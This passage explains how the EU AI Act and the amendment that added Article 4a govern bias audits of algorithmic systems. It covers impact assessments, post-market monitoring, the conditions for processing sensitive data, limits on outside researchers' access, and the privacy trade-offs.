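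The assessment under Article 27 is due before a system's first use. The deployer describes which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. A city could name migrants as an affected group and meet these requirements without calculating how often the model flags them. The duty applies to public bodies, and to private companies that provide public services or use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that screens applicants with hiring software doesn't have to make the assessment.

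Article 72 comes closest to an audit of operational data. Providers must collect and analyse information about a system's performance throughout its life, some of it from deployers, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. A provider that analysed performance separately for each group could notice a reversal like the one in Amsterdam. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan. The European Union had planned a binding template but dropped it to give providers more flexibility.

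### Processing protected data to detect bias

EU data-protection law generally prohibits organisations from processing especially sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age aren't on that list. Article 10(5) of the original Act created an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to find and correct bias. The amendment deleted it and put a broader version in Article 4a, which also covers deployers and systems that aren't high-risk. The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

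- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality rules and with a record of each access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
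- Its records explain why it needed the data.

A provider that wants to use real records can cite the simulations as evidence that it meets the first condition, because synthetic records preserved disparities badly. But noisy totals were accurate for large groups, so a provider that only needs to compare selection rates may struggle to show that it also needs individual records.

The fourth condition is a problem for independent auditors. An outside researcher clearly counts as another party, but the article doesn't specify whether a contractor auditing on the provider's behalf does too. One solution is for the auditor to write the tests and the provider to run them, as in Amsterdam.

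Article 4a allows deployers to look for bias but expressly doesn't require them to. A city can therefore decline to collect the data needed to find out how its model treats ethnic minorities.

### What outsiders still can't demand

None of these articles entitles a journalist, a researcher or a campaign group to the training data, the logs, the protected attributes or black-box access. Unlike New York's Local Law 144, the Act doesn't require employers to publish counts of applicants by sex and race.

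Public authorities have more power. The national authorities that enforce the Act can obtain a provider's documentation and, where necessary, its training data. Bodies that enforce discrimination law can request documents through these authorities. The Commission's AI Office can appoint independent auditors and order access to a system, but only if it supervises that system. It mainly supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model and systems that are part of very large online platforms. Even when an authority obtains a thorough audit, the public may never see it, as happened with the child-protection model.

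Researchers have stronger rights to data from social media companies. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can obtain data from very large platforms, and a platform that wants to refuse has to justify the refusal. Zaccour and colleagues suggest this law as a model for the public sector, where governments have often refused access. The Dutch government wouldn't allow a technical audit of SyRI, its welfare-fraud system. The British government stopped using a visa algorithm in 2020 after a legal challenge, but never released further information about it.

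### The privacy objection

The argument against wider access is that every file of people's ethnicity, health or religion creates a new risk. Yuan and Wang point out that holding such files makes auditors targets for hackers, and that auditors may lack the means to defend themselves. Even published totals can expose someone if an attacker combines them with other data. A person harmed by a leak gains little from learning that the model was fair on average. National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data-protection bodies advised that processing sensitive data to detect bias should still be allowed only where strictly necessary, within clear limits and with robust safeguards.

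One argument for sharing the data is that withholding it also harms people, because nobody can measure discrimination against a group without knowing who belongs to it. The European Union accepts this in the preamble to the amendment, which calls bias detection a substantial public interest. Zaccour and colleagues add that the data-protection rule against collecting more data than necessary also requires the data to be adequate for its purpose. Companies already train models on large amounts of personal data under that rule, and the researchers see no reason why it should prevent an audit of those models.

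Adding noise to totals considerably reduces the conflict between privacy and auditing for large groups. The conflict is hardest to resolve for small groups, such as women of a particular ethnic minority in a single city, because the noise that protects them can hide how the model treats them, and their individual records are the easiest to identify. An auditor who wants to study such a group needs real records under strict control. A trusted third party could hold the protected attributes, link them to the system's decisions and run the auditor's tests, so that neither the auditor nor the system's owner sees both the attributes and the decisions.
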